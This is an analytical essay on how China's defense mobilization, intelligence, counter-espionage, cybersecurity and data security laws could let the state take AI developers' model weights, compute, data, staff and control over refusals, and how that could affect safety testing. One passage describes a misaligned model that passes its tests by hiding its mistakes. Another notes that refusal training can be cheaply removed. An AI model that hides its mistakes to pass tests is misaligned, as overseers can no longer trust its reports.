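# China's defense mobilization and intelligence laws and their reach over AI companies

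## What the laws cover and what an AI company has that the state may want

The National Defense Mobilization Law governs how the Chinese state turns civilian resources to military use. China's legislature passed it in 2010 and rewrote it on 28 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) translates the official definition of mobilization as measures to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities". Besides the trucks, ships, fuel and reservists that people usually picture, an army could now use the large AI models of companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the people and machines that produce them. A second statute, the National Intelligence Law of 2017, requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, even when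 there is no crisis.

Both laws bear on what the Chinese state could lawfully require of an AI developer (a company that trains large AI models) in a war or severe crisis, and on what would happen to that developer's safety practices. These practices are the steps a developer takes, voluntarily or because a regulator demands them, to find and limit dangerous behavior in its models. Much of what the state could require is set out in statute, but predicting the effect on safety practices takes a good deal of inference because nobody has yet observed a leading AI developer going through a mobilization.

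The mobilization law's reach over AI is partly a matter of interpretation. Article 8 commits the state to developing mobilization forces in "emerging fields" but does not list them. Xu Kui, a professor at the military's National Defense University, listed the sea, space, cyberspace, biology and artificial intelligence in an interview with 佟 (2026), *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*. His interpretation is not binding, but it appeared in the armed forces' own newspaper less than a month after the law took effect, and officials seem unlikely to argue for a narrower list.

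### Who decides

Chinese law openly places the Communist Party in charge. Article 1 of the Constitution, as translated in NPC Observer's *Constitution of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), makes Party leadership the defining feature of the Chinese system. Article 17 of the mobilization law, reproduced in Chinese in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), puts the commission that coordinates mobilization nationwide under the unified leadership of the Party's Central Committee. Each local commission works under the Party committee at its own level. Xi Jinping is head of the Party, President, and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Party leadership would therefore almost certainly make a decision before the formal steps that follow, which give that decision legal force.

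Formally, four actors take part in a mobilization decision:

1. The State Council, which is China's central government, and the Central Military Commission put a motion to the NPC Standing Committee.
2. The NPC Standing Committee, the standing body of the National People's Congress (China's legislature), decides on general mobilization, which covers the whole country, or partial mobilization.
3. The President issues the mobilization order.
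4. The State Council and the Central Military Commission carry it out, and local governments organize the tasks that reach them from above.

Under the National Defense Law, the State Council leads economic mobilization and the Central Military Commission leads the mobilization of the armed forces and reserves, according to the official English version at China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). A private AI company would fall mostly under economic mobilization, so a developer in Hangzhou, for example, would probably hear first from a city or provincial office rather than the military.

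Article 14 of the mobilization law allows the State Council and the Central Military Commission to take necessary mobilization measures on their own, while reporting to the Standing Committee, when a direct threat calls for an immediate response. The article sets no deadline for the Standing Committee to approve or reject these measures.

Outside checks on these powers are weak. The Standing Committee oversees both bodies, and its members may not hold executive office. But it also decides on mobilization and interprets the Constitution and the laws, including the mobilization law. Only the full National People's Congress, which ordinarily meets once a year, can overturn its decisions.

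### How a law ranks against a regulation and a ministry rule

What an official may demand of a company depends on the kind of document that authorizes the demand. The Legislation Law, which NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) says has "semi-constitutional status", ranks these documents. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, administrative regulations issued by the State Council, and rules issued by individual ministries and agencies. A lower document may not contradict a higher one. The official English text of the Legislation Law is in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023).

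Only a law can define crimes and punishments or authorize the state to take private property, whether by requisition (compulsory temporary use) or expropriation (compulsory transfer of ownership). The Constitution also requires the state to compensate the owner. A ministry may not reduce a company's rights or add to its obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council document. The Central Military Commission can issue military regulations, but these apply within the armed forces. The military therefore needs a statute to compel a private AI developer, and the mobilization law is the obvious one.

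The ranking matters for safety because China's main rules for AI developers are low in it. Seven ministries and agencies issued the 2023 measures on generative AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The internet regulator signed first and the economic planning commission second. If an obligation under those measures conflicted with one under the mobilization law, the mobilization law would prevail. Nobody has tested such a conflict, and direct conflicts may be rare, since an order to hurry can leave too little time for a safety test without contradicting any rule.

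If the government found its powers over AI companies too narrow in a crisis, it could also widen them within days. A bill normally goes through three readings in the Standing Committee, but in an emergency one is enough. The legislature can also authorize the State Council to regulate requisition by itself for up to five years where no law yet covers the point.

### War, emergency and mobilization

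News coverage tends to run together three conditions that the Constitution keeps apart. They have different triggers, and different bodies decide on them.

| Condition | Who decides | Who proclaims it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of war | The National People's Congress, or its Standing Committee when the congress is not in session | The President | For the Standing Committee: an armed attack on China, or a treaty duty of common defense |
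| State of emergency | The Standing Committee, for the whole country or for entire provinces; the State Council, for parts of a province | The President, following a Standing Committee decision | None in the articles that assign the power |
| General or partial mobilization | The Standing Committee | The President, by a mobilization order | Under the mobilization law, a threat to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests |

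Under Article 80 of the Constitution, the President proclaims emergencies based on decisions of the legislature, so this role does not seem to cover the smaller emergencies that the State Council declares by itself under Article 89.

The third row matters most to an AI developer, and its trigger is by far the loosest. The Standing Committee can declare war only after an attack or under a treaty, but it can order mobilization before any war, in response to a threat. That includes a threat to "development interests", which could cover a blockade or perhaps severe sanctions. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) that the 2026 revision would likely let Beijing requisition civilian assets in confrontations short of war. Its analysts were worried about ferries and cargo ships being used for a landing on Taiwan, but the trigger is not specific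 to ships.

Some duties in the mobilization law apply in peacetime, but the heavier ones begin only when the state decides on mobilization. Declaring a state of emergency is a separate decision, so the Standing Committee could put a whole province under emergency rule without triggering the heavier duties.

### What an AI developer has

Li Weihai, who heads the national security school at China University of Political Science and Law, told 佟 that the revised law extends mobilization beyond its traditional objects of people, goods and money to data support, the scheduling of computing power and network protection. The state's peacetime planning also covers computing and data. The five-year plan adopted in 2026 (NPC Observer's copy of *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, 2026) has a chapter on the supply of compute, algorithms and data. Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National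 Mobilization*, which analyzed the bill before it passed, describes civilian technology as a possible foundation for military operations. None of these sources breaks an AI company down into parts, but doing so is useful here because the five things a developer has differ greatly in how easily a state can take them.

**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Because weights are files, the state can copy them and leave the developer's copy in place, which makes the idea of returning requisitioned property largely meaningless. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of many of their models, and the state needs no legal power to obtain those because anyone can download them. Its legal powers matter for the weights a company has not released, including those of models still in training.

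**Compute** means the chips and data centers that train and run models. A chip that the army is using is unavailable to anyone else. Developers often rent their compute from cloud companies, so the state could order a cloud company to provide computing power, and the developer would lose its capacity without receiving an order itself. Lost compute is also hard to replace because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Carnegie Endowment found that the first controls did less damage than Chinese developers had feared, because of stockpiles and chips that Nvidia redesigned to comply. In a war, stockpiles might make up most of the remaining supply.

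**Data** includes the text and images a model learns from and the records of what users type into it. An army might want the training data to build its own systems, while an intelligence service would care more about the user records, in peacetime as well as in war.

**Staff** are the hardest asset to use effectively if taken by force. A fairly small number of engineers hold most of the knowledge of how to train a large model and what went wrong in earlier attempts. The state can call up people or assign them work, and Xu describes a reserve pool that now includes technical specialists who have joined the militia or registered for service. Safety testing relies on the same small group, so it may suffer when they leave, even if nobody intends that.

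**Control over what the models refuse to do** is the least tangible of the five. Developers train models to decline requests such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and, in China, requests on a range of political topics. They often add filters around the model to catch what the training missed. Further training can weaken or remove the trained refusals, often at low cost. A state body that had the weights could do that without the company's help. To change how the company's public service behaves, it would have to instruct the company, which is a separate legal act and may need separate legal grounds.

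Refusals guard against people who misuse a model, while other safety practices deal with faults in the model itself. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For instance, it may have learned to pass its tests by hiding its mistakes. Developers cannot reliably determine a model's aims from its weights, so they depend on testing it before deployment, when a failure does little harm and they can still retrain the model or hold it back. An undiscovered fault is much harder to correct once the model is running inside other systems or its weights have spread.

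### Standing duties and crisis powers

The state has two kinds of power over these assets. The first rests on a standing duty to help security or intelligence bodies, which applies in peacetime with no declared crisis. The best-known source of this duty is the National Intelligence Law. The National Defense Law imposes a broader and vaguer duty. Article 7 requires all enterprises to support national defense "in accordance with the law", and Article 11 makes those that refuse their defense obligations legally liable. Neither article specifies what a company must hand over, so the phrase "in accordance with the law" leaves much of that to other laws.

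The second kind of power needs a mobilization decision. Article 10 of the mobilization law requires organizations and citizens to complete their preparations in peacetime and to perform the tasks the state sets after it decides on mobilization. Because preparation is also mandatory, the law contains both kinds of power. Officials already run a mobilization potential survey, which counts civilian resources that could serve defense, and respondents must answer truthfully and in full. After a mobilization decision, companies that supply technology, data or software for military research and production must put those needs ahead of their other customers' (Article 49).

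In peacetime, an intelligence officer can cite a standing duty to ask a developer for help with a particular investigation, perhaps for one user's records. To move all of the company's work onto a military footing, officials would generally rely on a mobilization decision, or on the shortcut in Article 14 until the Standing Committee acts. The standing duties continue during a crisis, so a mobilized developer would be subject to both sets of duties. Because the survey runs in peacetime, officials could know how many chips a company has, and where they are, well before anyone proposes to use them.

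## The first mobilization law and its reorganization, 2010 to 2025

The People's Republic of China passed its first statute devoted to mobilization in 2010, about sixty years after its founding, as *Some Thoughts on China's National Defense Mobilization* (Ouyang, 2016) points out. During the Korean War, the Central Military Commission, the regional command and the northeastern provinces ran the northeast as a single mobilization zone. Over the following decades, the government added separate bodies for air defense, military transport and arms production. Ouyang, a professor at the military's National Defense University, dates the turn toward a unified system to November 1994, when the state set up the National Defense Mobilization Commission and its local branches.

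The commission could study problems and coordinate other agencies, but it had little power to enforce anything. Chang (2024), in *National Defense Mobilization*, describes six working offices under it, five of them inside the military's general staff and logistics departments. The sixth, for economic mobilization, belonged to the state's economic planning commission, a civilian body. Many local civilian offices therefore answered to soldiers at the top, which people in China called "the military above, the people below". Chang notes that this arrangement technically breached the Constitution, which gives the army no authority over civilian agencies. Local officials had little reason to care about mobilization work, because they were promoted for economic growth and it did nothing to increase growth.

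It took another fifteen years to pass a law. *China's National Defense Mobilization Law* (Lee and Kim, 2023) traces the idea to 1984, when the leadership was introducing market reforms. The NPC Standing Committee put a bill on its agenda in 1998 but did not debate one until 20 April 2009. In *National mobilization law gets review* (Zhu, 2009), Pan Zheng, a researcher at the National Defense University, said that the army had wanted the law for years and that constant military and government reforms had delayed it. The Sichuan earthquake of May 2008 added some urgency, and *Defense mobilization law to be reviewed* (Peng and Cui, 2009) presented the bill as crucial to marshaling resources in such disasters.

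Defense News' *In China, State Bid for Military Control Goes Down, for Now* (2009) reported that Party and army leaders opposed the bill as a challenge to Party control of the military. This is hard to reconcile with Pan's account. The Standing Committee adopted the bill ten months later, on 26 February 2010, and its 72 articles took effect on 1 July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2010).

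### A law for factories, trucks and reservists

The National Defense Law of 1997 already let the state call on civilian resources, but there was no standard procedure for doing so. Cheng (2010), in *Is There Still a Need for War Time Mobilization?*, argued that the government could no longer rely mainly on administrative requisition in a changing economy, and that foreign investors would leave if they thought officials might simply seize their assets. A statute would tell companies and provinces what they had to provide and set out the limits of the state's authority. It would also let military planners in different regions count on getting comparable items within a set time.

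These items were mostly physical. Under the 2010 law, ministries kept strategic stockpiles and local military service offices kept track of reservists. Factories assigned to switch to military production, or to expand it, had to hold equipment, materials, parts and technology in reserve and keep skilled teams ready. After a mobilization decision, companies that supplied those factories with energy, materials, equipment or parts had to serve them first, but the law did not yet list technology, data or software among those supplies.

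Requisition followed a sequence that suits a truck or a ferry:

1. A military unit that needed civilian resources submitted a request. Requisition was available only after a mobilization decision, and only if stockpiles could not meet the need in time.
2. A government at county level or above organized the requisition, registered the property and gave the owner a receipt.
3. If the army needed the property modified, the state paid for the work.
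4. After use, the government restored the property to its original function and returned it. It paid compensation for whatever it could not repair or return, and for direct economic losses.

Household necessities and homes were exempt, but everyone had to accept any other lawful requisition. The 2009 draft set fines of up to 200,000 yuan for companies that refused to cooperate. Article 69 of the adopted law allowed the government to order a company to comply by a deadline, then compel it, and also to fine it, but specified no amount.

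### What the 2010 text meant for a technology company

The law treated technology companies mainly as carriers of communications. Telecom operators were among the businesses that owed "defense service", which meant supporting military operations, relieving war damage and helping to keep order. They also had to form specialist teams in peacetime. Online media had to carry mobilization publicity. Once the state had decided to mobilize, the special measures in Article 63 allowed controls on telecoms and information networks and special working arrangements inside companies.

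Article 54, the provision that mattered most, did not mention data or software. It defined the civilian resources open to requisition as facilities, equipment, premises and "other materials" used in production, services and daily life. The Chinese word for materials, *wuzi*, ordinarily means physical supplies. The 2010 law therefore applies unevenly to the five assets of an AI developer. The right-hand column is inferred from the wording, since no official ever had to apply the law to such a company in a mobilization.

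| Asset | Closest provisions in the 2010 law | Likely reach after a mobilization decision |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Article 54: facilities, equipment and premises | Clear |
| Staff | Articles 48 and 49: defense service for men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, with no age limit for specialists on particular tasks | Fairly clear, though for supporting operations rather than for research as such |
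| Data | None by name | Doubtful |
| Model weights | Article 54, if "other materials" could include files | Doubtful |
| Control over what models refuse | Article 63: controls on information networks | Indirect |

An official determined to get data or weights still had options. Article 63 ended with a catch-all that let the State Council and the Central Military Commission take any other necessary special measures. Officials could also have requisitioned the servers and taken whatever was on them. The gap in the 2010 law would probably have slowed officials and given the company grounds to object, but I doubt it would have protected the files for long in a war.

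In 2010 Cheng described Chinese military writings that had already proposed using universities and company facilities for wartime research and development. The first mobilization law did not include a requisition clause covering such research.

### How the law fell out of date

Richter and Wang (2025), in *China's Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System*, describe a system that began as an instrument of "people's war", with the whole society supporting the army. By their account, it drifted toward economic subsidies and disaster response in the mid to late 2000s, shortly before the 2010 law. They judge that most of that work had limited value for fighting a war. From 2015 Xi Jinping's military reforms turned the system back toward war, and in 2016 the Central Military Commission gained its own mobilization department.

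The Party leadership decided in 2019 to reform mobilization as a whole, according to the official explanation of the 2026 draft. Its main concern was the division of labor between soldiers and civilians. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, lists complaints that Chinese military media and scholars had made: unclear chains of command, too few staff, officials who ignored their legal duties, and an army stuck with administrative work that civilians should have done.

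In December 2020, before the reform reached the mobilization law, the Standing Committee revised the National Defense Law, the general statute on defense and the armed forces. Article 47, in China Daily's English text, allows mobilization when "development interests" are under threat, whereas the 2010 mobilization law listed only sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security. 謝 (2021), in *解析中國大陸2021年新《國防法》*, a study in a Taiwanese air force journal, found no single official definition of "development interests" and interpreted the term as covering economic, political and social development, with the leadership free to judge when a threat exists.

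謝's further conclusion that China could now go to war over such interests overreads the law, because the constitutional conditions for declaring war did not change. But the government could have mobilized over them, because the two statutes had different triggers from January 2021 until October 2026 and it could have cited the broader one.

The revised National Defense Law also covered a wider range of property. Article 51 permits the state to expropriate or requisition equipment, facilities, vehicles, premises and "other properties" for mobilization. Software fits more easily under "properties" than under "materials", so Article 51 would have been a better starting point for a government lawyer seeking authority over model weights in 2021. But the article also requires the state to act "in accordance with the law", and the detailed procedure still dated from 2010 and was designed for things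 that can be registered and returned.

### The 2021 decision and the new offices

On 23 October 2021 the Standing Committee decided to "temporarily adjust" the application of parts of the mobilization law and the laws on civil air defense, defense transportation and defense education while the reform went on. According to the English text from the National People's Congress (2021), the affected provisions concern leadership, the division of functions between military and civilian authorities, working institutions, and the direction and use of mobilization resources. Decisions of the Party's Central Committee and regulations of the State Council and the Central Military Commission would apply instead. The decision took effect the next day and set no end date, but it provided for the legislature to revise the laws when the reforms were ready.

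The suspension covered only part of the mobilization law. The list omits the trigger for mobilization and the penalties. It is unclear whether requisition was suspended, because "direction and use of resources" could include it. Still, for almost five years, the 2010 law's rules on who would give orders in a mobilization may not have applied. The episode also shows how easily Party decisions could displace parts of a statute once the legislature had agreed. Global Times' *Chinese legislators adjust national defense mobilization laws amid tense China-US ties* (2021) quoted a military commentator, Song Zhongping, who linked the move to tension with the United States and over Taiwan. Tension may have added pressure, but the Party had ordered the reform two years earlier.

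As a result, provinces and cities opened new mobilization offices at the end of 2022, built from their existing civil air defense offices. These took over administrative work from the military's provincial commands. Chang reports that they answer to the economic planning commission, which also co-signed China's 2023 rules on generative AI. One civilian agency therefore now helps both regulate AI developers and prepare the economy for war. In Chang's view, the army gave up administrative work but strengthened its guiding role, with the army specifying what it needs and the civilian offices arranging it.

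It is unclear whether the reforms have made the system work better. Thorne judged that they had probably not had their full effect by early 2024. Richter and Wang expect the planners to struggle because the same officials must also revive the economy. They also warn that Beijing could exaggerate the system's readiness in order to deter the United States.

By April 2026 the government was ready to write the changes into the law. Xinhua's *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading* (2026) described some of the 2010 provisions as "no longer adequate". The official explanation of the draft is mostly about organization: Party leadership, the commission's functions, planning, reserves and stockpiles. Its summary of the main changes mentions neither data nor AI. In his October interview with 佟, Xu Kui cited both the Party's reform and the spread of "intelligent"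 warfare as reasons for the revision. The revision seems to have started as an effort to fix the bureaucracy, with technology as a second motive that officials stressed more after the law passed.

### Sixteen years without a mobilization order

The Standing Committee appears never to have ordered general or partial mobilization under the 2010 law. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. The official explanation credits the law with strengthening mobilization work and capability since 2010 but mentions no mobilization decision. Thorne's recent examples of successful mass mobilization are the Covid-19 pandemic and the evacuations after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and he ties neither to a mobilization order. A secret order also seems implausible, because the people and companies it bound would have had to be told. The emergency shortcut, then in Article 9, could have left less evidence,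 but there is no sign that it was used either.

The mobilization system itself was active, and had been before the law existed. Ouyang counts more than 62,000 militia members and reservists in the response to the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, plus 13,000 specialists in civil air defense, transport and communications. They found 2,298 survivors and moved over 300,000 tons of supplies. Officials organized this response without a mobilization law, which suggests that they can get a great deal of help for a popular cause through ordinary channels.

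Such cases are a poor guide to what would happen to an AI developer. Earthquake relief needs people, trucks and supplies, and few companies want to be seen refusing. There is no observed case of officials requisitioning a company's most valuable asset in a long crisis, or putting a price on it afterwards. No mobilization produced a ruling on whether "other materials" included software, and the Article 69 fines were never tested against a large company resisting a wartime requisition. Predictions of how the law would work have to rely on its wording, commentary by people close to the military, and evidence from disasters and exercises. Even exercises are an imperfect substitute, because Article 59 left requisition for them to separate regulations.

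The peacetime half of the system has a longer record. Thorne describes "new-type" militia units that recruit professionals in cybersecurity, robotics and AI, including from private companies, so recruitment had already moved beyond the industries named in the 2010 law. But he also reports that militia training is poor, partly because military demands conflict with those of the members' employers, and that data on the country's resources are unreliable. New survey and auditing procedures in 2018 and 2021 reportedly brought moderate improvement. Officials trying to mobilize an AI developer might therefore start with an outdated or incorrect count of its chips and engineers.

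## Security and intelligence laws since 2014: the duty to assist in peacetime

While the mobilization law went unused, the legislature passed five statutes that require companies to help the security services even when no crisis has been declared. Most of that help goes to two civilian services: the state security organs (the Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus), which handle intelligence and counterintelligence, and the public security organs, which are the police. None of the duties to assist mentions AI, so their effect on an AI developer depends on how broadly general terms such as "data", "network operator" and "necessary support" apply.

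### The Counter-Espionage Law, 2014 and 2023

The Standing Committee adopted the Counter-Espionage Law on 1 November 2014. Article 4 made every enterprise responsible for preventing and stopping espionage, according to the Meizhou city government's copy of the Chinese text. Once an investigation began, organizations had to provide relevant information or evidence honestly and "may not refuse", according to Du and Yu's (2020) summary on the legal website China Justice Observer. This wording is blunter than anything in the better-known intelligence law of 2017, but the duty covered only espionage investigations.

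The legislature widened the scope of those investigations when it revised the law in April 2023. The law had defined espionage as stealing or illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence. Article 4 of the revised law adds any other document, data, material or article related to national security (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). That wording could plausibly cover an unreleased model's weights, so a suspected leak of weights to a foreign company might now be an espionage case, and the developer would then have to open its records to investigators.

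The duty to provide evidence is now in Article 32. Article 26 lets state security officers inspect and take documents and data with approval from the head of a bureau at city level or above, and only as far as the task requires. Article 41, also in China Daily's text, requires telecom operators, internet service providers and delivery companies to give "necessary support and assistance" to an espionage investigation. A company with a public chatbot probably counts as an internet service provider. Article 11 lets officers use what they collect only for counter-espionage work.

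Refusing to hand over data brings a fine under the Data Security Law. People who deliberately obstruct officers, or who know of an espionage crime and withhold evidence of it, face a warning or up to ten days' detention, possibly with a fine of up to 30,000 yuan. More serious cases can be crimes.

### The National Security Law and its crisis articles

The National Security Law of 1 July 2015 is a framework statute. Much of it commits the state to goals in fields from food supply to outer space, and it took effect on the day it passed. Articles 77 and 79 contain the main duties for companies. According to DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), a translation from a Stanford University project, Article 77 obliges organizations to:

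- report signs of activity that harms national security, and provide truthful evidence of it;
- give "necessary support and assistance" to the state security organs, the police and "relevant military bodies";
- keep any state secrets they learn.

Article 79 adds that enterprises must cooperate when government departments adopt security measures. The law's definition of national security includes "sustained development of the economy and society" and is so broad that an official could connect almost any large AI company to national security.

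Article 13 makes organizations that neglect these duties liable "according to the law" but specifies no fine or detention. To punish an uncooperative developer, an official would need a penalty from another statute. The law's safeguards are similarly general. Article 43 forbids officials to exceed their powers or infringe lawful rights, Article 81 provides for compensation for property damage, and Article 82 lets organizations file complaints.

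The crisis articles connect these peacetime duties to war, emergency and mobilization. They work in stages:

1. When a major event endangers national security, central departments and local governments activate emergency plans under the direction of the Party's national security leadership (Article 63). This stage needs no formal declaration.
2. If an event is grave enough to require a state of emergency, a state of war or mobilization, the bodies that the Constitution names decide on it (Article 64).
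3. After that decision, the agencies managing the crisis may take special measures that restrict the rights of citizens and organizations and add to their duties (Article 65).
4. Once the danger has passed, the agencies must lift the measures promptly (Article 68).

Article 65 uses the same Chinese term for "special measures" as the mobilization law, but here the term covers all three conditions. The article lists no measures and requires agencies to act under existing laws or NPC Standing Committee provisions, so an agency cannot rely on Article 65 alone to take over a data center. But the Standing Committee could fill a gap with its own provision without first revising the mobilization law.

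Article 66 requires crisis measures to match the nature, extent and scope of the likely harm. Where several measures are available, agencies must choose the one that best protects the rights of citizens and organizations. If the army needs a model to translate intercepted messages, an AI developer could offer to run the model for the army and argue under this rule that handing over the weights is unnecessary. Article 83 adds that exceptional restrictions may not exceed the real needs of national security.

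Article 66 is weak on enforcement. It does not name a body to hear a company's objection before a measure takes effect, and the officials who choose the measure also judge whether a milder one would be enough. The article may still matter inside the bureaucracy, for instance if the internet regulator wanted grounds to object to another agency's plan.

### The Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law, adopted in November 2016 and in force since June 2017, requires network operators to provide "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security organs when these lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. The article imposing this duty does not mention military intelligence. Network operators include the owners and managers of networks and companies that provide services over them, so the duty covers nearly every AI developer with an online product.

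The provision was Article 28 for eight years, and older commentary still cites it by that number. It became Article 30 when an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, as shown in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the English text from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The current Article 28 covers security testing and the publication of software flaws.

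The law does not define "technical support." Decrypting a file or extracting one user's chat history would surely qualify. Retraining a model to answer questions it normally refuses might also qualify if an investigation needed it, though that would be a broad reading of a provision written for telecom and internet companies. To ensure there are records to request, other articles require operators to keep network logs for at least six months (Article 23) and require providers of services such as messaging and online publishing to obtain users' real identities (Article 26).

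Article 47 of the law requires agencies responsible for cybersecurity to keep the personal information and trade secrets they obtain confidential. Article 32 allows officials to use information obtained through cybersecurity protection work only for that purpose, but it is doubtful whether this limit applies to a criminal or intelligence investigation under Article 30.

Under the 2016 text, an operator that refused to provide technical support faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it then ignored an order to comply or if the case was serious. Managers and other staff directly responsible faced fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. The amendment renumbered the penalty chapter. According to the Library of Congress, it also increased fines for violations of cybersecurity obligations. Because the amendment tightened the law, it probably kept the penalty for refusing support. The largest new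 fines, up to 10 million yuan, apply to security failures with exceptionally severe consequences, such as the loss of a critical system's main functions.

The amendment also added Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and compute, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. China's detailed AI rules are mostly low-ranking ministry measures, so being able to cite a statute as well would help a regulator defend safety tests in a crisis. Its case would still be weak, because Article 20 describes what the state will do and does not require any company to test a model.

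### What the National Intelligence Law allows

The National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017, one day after the Standing Committee adopted it. The legislature amended it in April 2018 in a decision that changed six laws. The 2018 version seems to be current, because JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, still presented it as the latest when it updated its translation in March 2026.

Under Article 5, the state security organs, the intelligence units of the police, and military intelligence may use the law's powers, according to the Henan provincial government's copy of the Chinese text. Including military intelligence gives the armed forces a way to reach a private developer in peacetime without relying on the mobilization law. However, this route is for intelligence work and would be a poor basis for running a company's data centers for general military use.

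The purposes of intelligence work are broad. Article 11 directs the agencies to collect information on acts that harm China's security or interests and have a foreign connection, and Article 2 lists informing the state's major decisions as a purpose. Article 10 allows the agencies to operate inside and outside China. Article 22 tells them to use science and technology to improve how they screen and analyze information, which large AI models do well. An agency could therefore approach a developer for what the company knows about its users, for the model itself, or for both.

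Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies make specific demands. They may require any organization or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to China Justice Observer's English summary.

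Lawyers and governments disagree about how much these articles compel. The text does not define "necessary", and neither article requires the agency to put a demand in writing, show that it has tried other means, or get a court's permission. The articles also do not contain the words "may not refuse", which appear in the Counter-Espionage Law.

Under Article 12, agencies may establish cooperative relationships with individuals and organizations and commission work from them. This could cover a contract to adapt a language model for intelligence analysts, or a quiet arrangement with a single engineer. The term "cooperative relationship" suggests agreement, since cooperation of this kind is hard to impose, and Article 9 provides rewards for major contributions. But a company negotiating under Article 12 knows that the agency can invoke Article 14 instead, which may make the agreement less voluntary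 than it looks.

**Powers that do not need the company's help.** Articles 15 to 17 authorize officers to act for themselves:

- Article 15 permits "technical reconnaissance measures", generally understood to mean covert surveillance such as interception, after strict approval procedures. It also lets agencies protect officers' identities.
- Article 16 lets officers with approval and identification enter restricted premises, question people, and inspect or take files, materials and articles.
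- Article 17 lets officers use an organization's vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings ahead of others, or requisition them. They may install their own equipment there if necessary. The agency must return or restore the property promptly, pay for its use and compensate for losses.

These powers cover some of a developer's five assets better than others. Article 16 easily covers user records because it refers to "materials" in general, though it was written with paper files in mind. It probably covers model weights too, since a copy on a hard drive is both a material and an article. Compute is a weaker fit. Article 17 allows an agency to requisition a building and set up equipment in it, and a server might count as communications equipment, but its list does not mention computing facilities. To get a large share of a company's chips, an agency would more likely rely on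 Article 14 or pay for them.

Staff must answer questions and give support, but the law does not allow an engineer to be transferred to an agency against their will. It also does not mention control over what a model refuses to do. An agency that wanted a version without refusals could take the weights under Article 16 and retrain them itself, or demand the work as "support" under Article 14. The second option is less work for the agency if the company's engineers know the model well.

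**Limits.** Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organizations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed or abuse their powers, profit from them, or leak state secrets, trade secrets or personal information. Article 27 lets anyone report an abuse, prohibits retaliation, and requires the body that receives the report to investigate promptly and tell the person the result. Under Article 31, officers who break these rules face discipline or prosecution.

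If an officer sold a developer's model weights to a competitor, these provisions would help the developer. They offer less protection against an agency that keeps the weights and uses them for its own work, because that is not a leak. The approval procedures in Articles 15 and 16 depend on "relevant state provisions", which the law does not reproduce, so a company facing a demand cannot tell from the statute who should have approved it. The agencies also supervise their own staff under Article 26, and a complaint under Article 27 does not suspend the demand.

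Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law punishes people who obstruct lawful intelligence work. The intelligence agency can recommend that their employer discipline them, or the state security organs or police can issue a warning or detain them for up to 15 days. Obstruction that amounts to a crime leads to prosecution. The article provides no fine for the company, so executives and engineers bear the risk personally. Whether politely declining to help counts as "obstruction" is an open legal question that matters a good deal to the dispute over Article 7.

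### Secrecy for companies that help

A company that assists an intelligence agency must also keep that assistance secret. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires it to protect "secrets of state intelligence work", a phrase the law does not define. The penalty in Article 29 is slightly narrower, applying to leaks of state secrets related to intelligence work. Offenders face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in criminal cases. Few executives are likely to risk disclosing information covered by Article 7 but not Article 29. The National Security Law and the revised Counter-Espionage Law also impose secrecy duties.

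The secrecy duty in Article 7 limits what outsiders can learn. Some American technology companies publish counts of the government requests they receive, within limits set by US secrecy rules. A Chinese developer that published a count of intelligence requests would risk breaking Article 7, and the law has no provision for publishing totals. A developer's statement that it has never received a request is therefore weak evidence, because a company that had received one might have to say the same thing or say nothing. The absence of published cases is weak evidence for the same reason.

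Secrecy could also interfere with safety practices. If an agency asked a developer for a version of its model with weakened refusals, the engineers doing the work might be unable to tell the colleagues who test the company's models or the regulator that reviewed the public version. If retraining introduced a new fault, the people best placed to find it might not know that the version existed. This is an inference from the text of the law, and there is no known case. An agency could avoid the problem by clearing a few safety staff to see the work, but the law leaves that choice to the agency.

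### The Data Security Law

Legislators passed the Data Security Law on 10 June 2021, and it took effect on 1 September. *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*, by the American law firm Haynes Boone, describes this law, the Cybersecurity Law and a privacy statute as the core of China's data regulation. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires the organizations and individuals concerned to cooperate when the police or state security organs need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The police and state security organs must go through strict approval procedures and act lawfully.

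Article 35 has a broad reach because Article 3 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. A file of model weights fits that definition far better than it fits the "other materials" of the 2010 mobilization law. Article 35 may therefore be the clearest peacetime basis for demanding a copy of an unreleased model, provided that a criminal or national security investigation needs it. On an ordinary reading, wanting a better chatbot for government use would not meet that condition, but officials could interpret "safeguarding national security" broadly.

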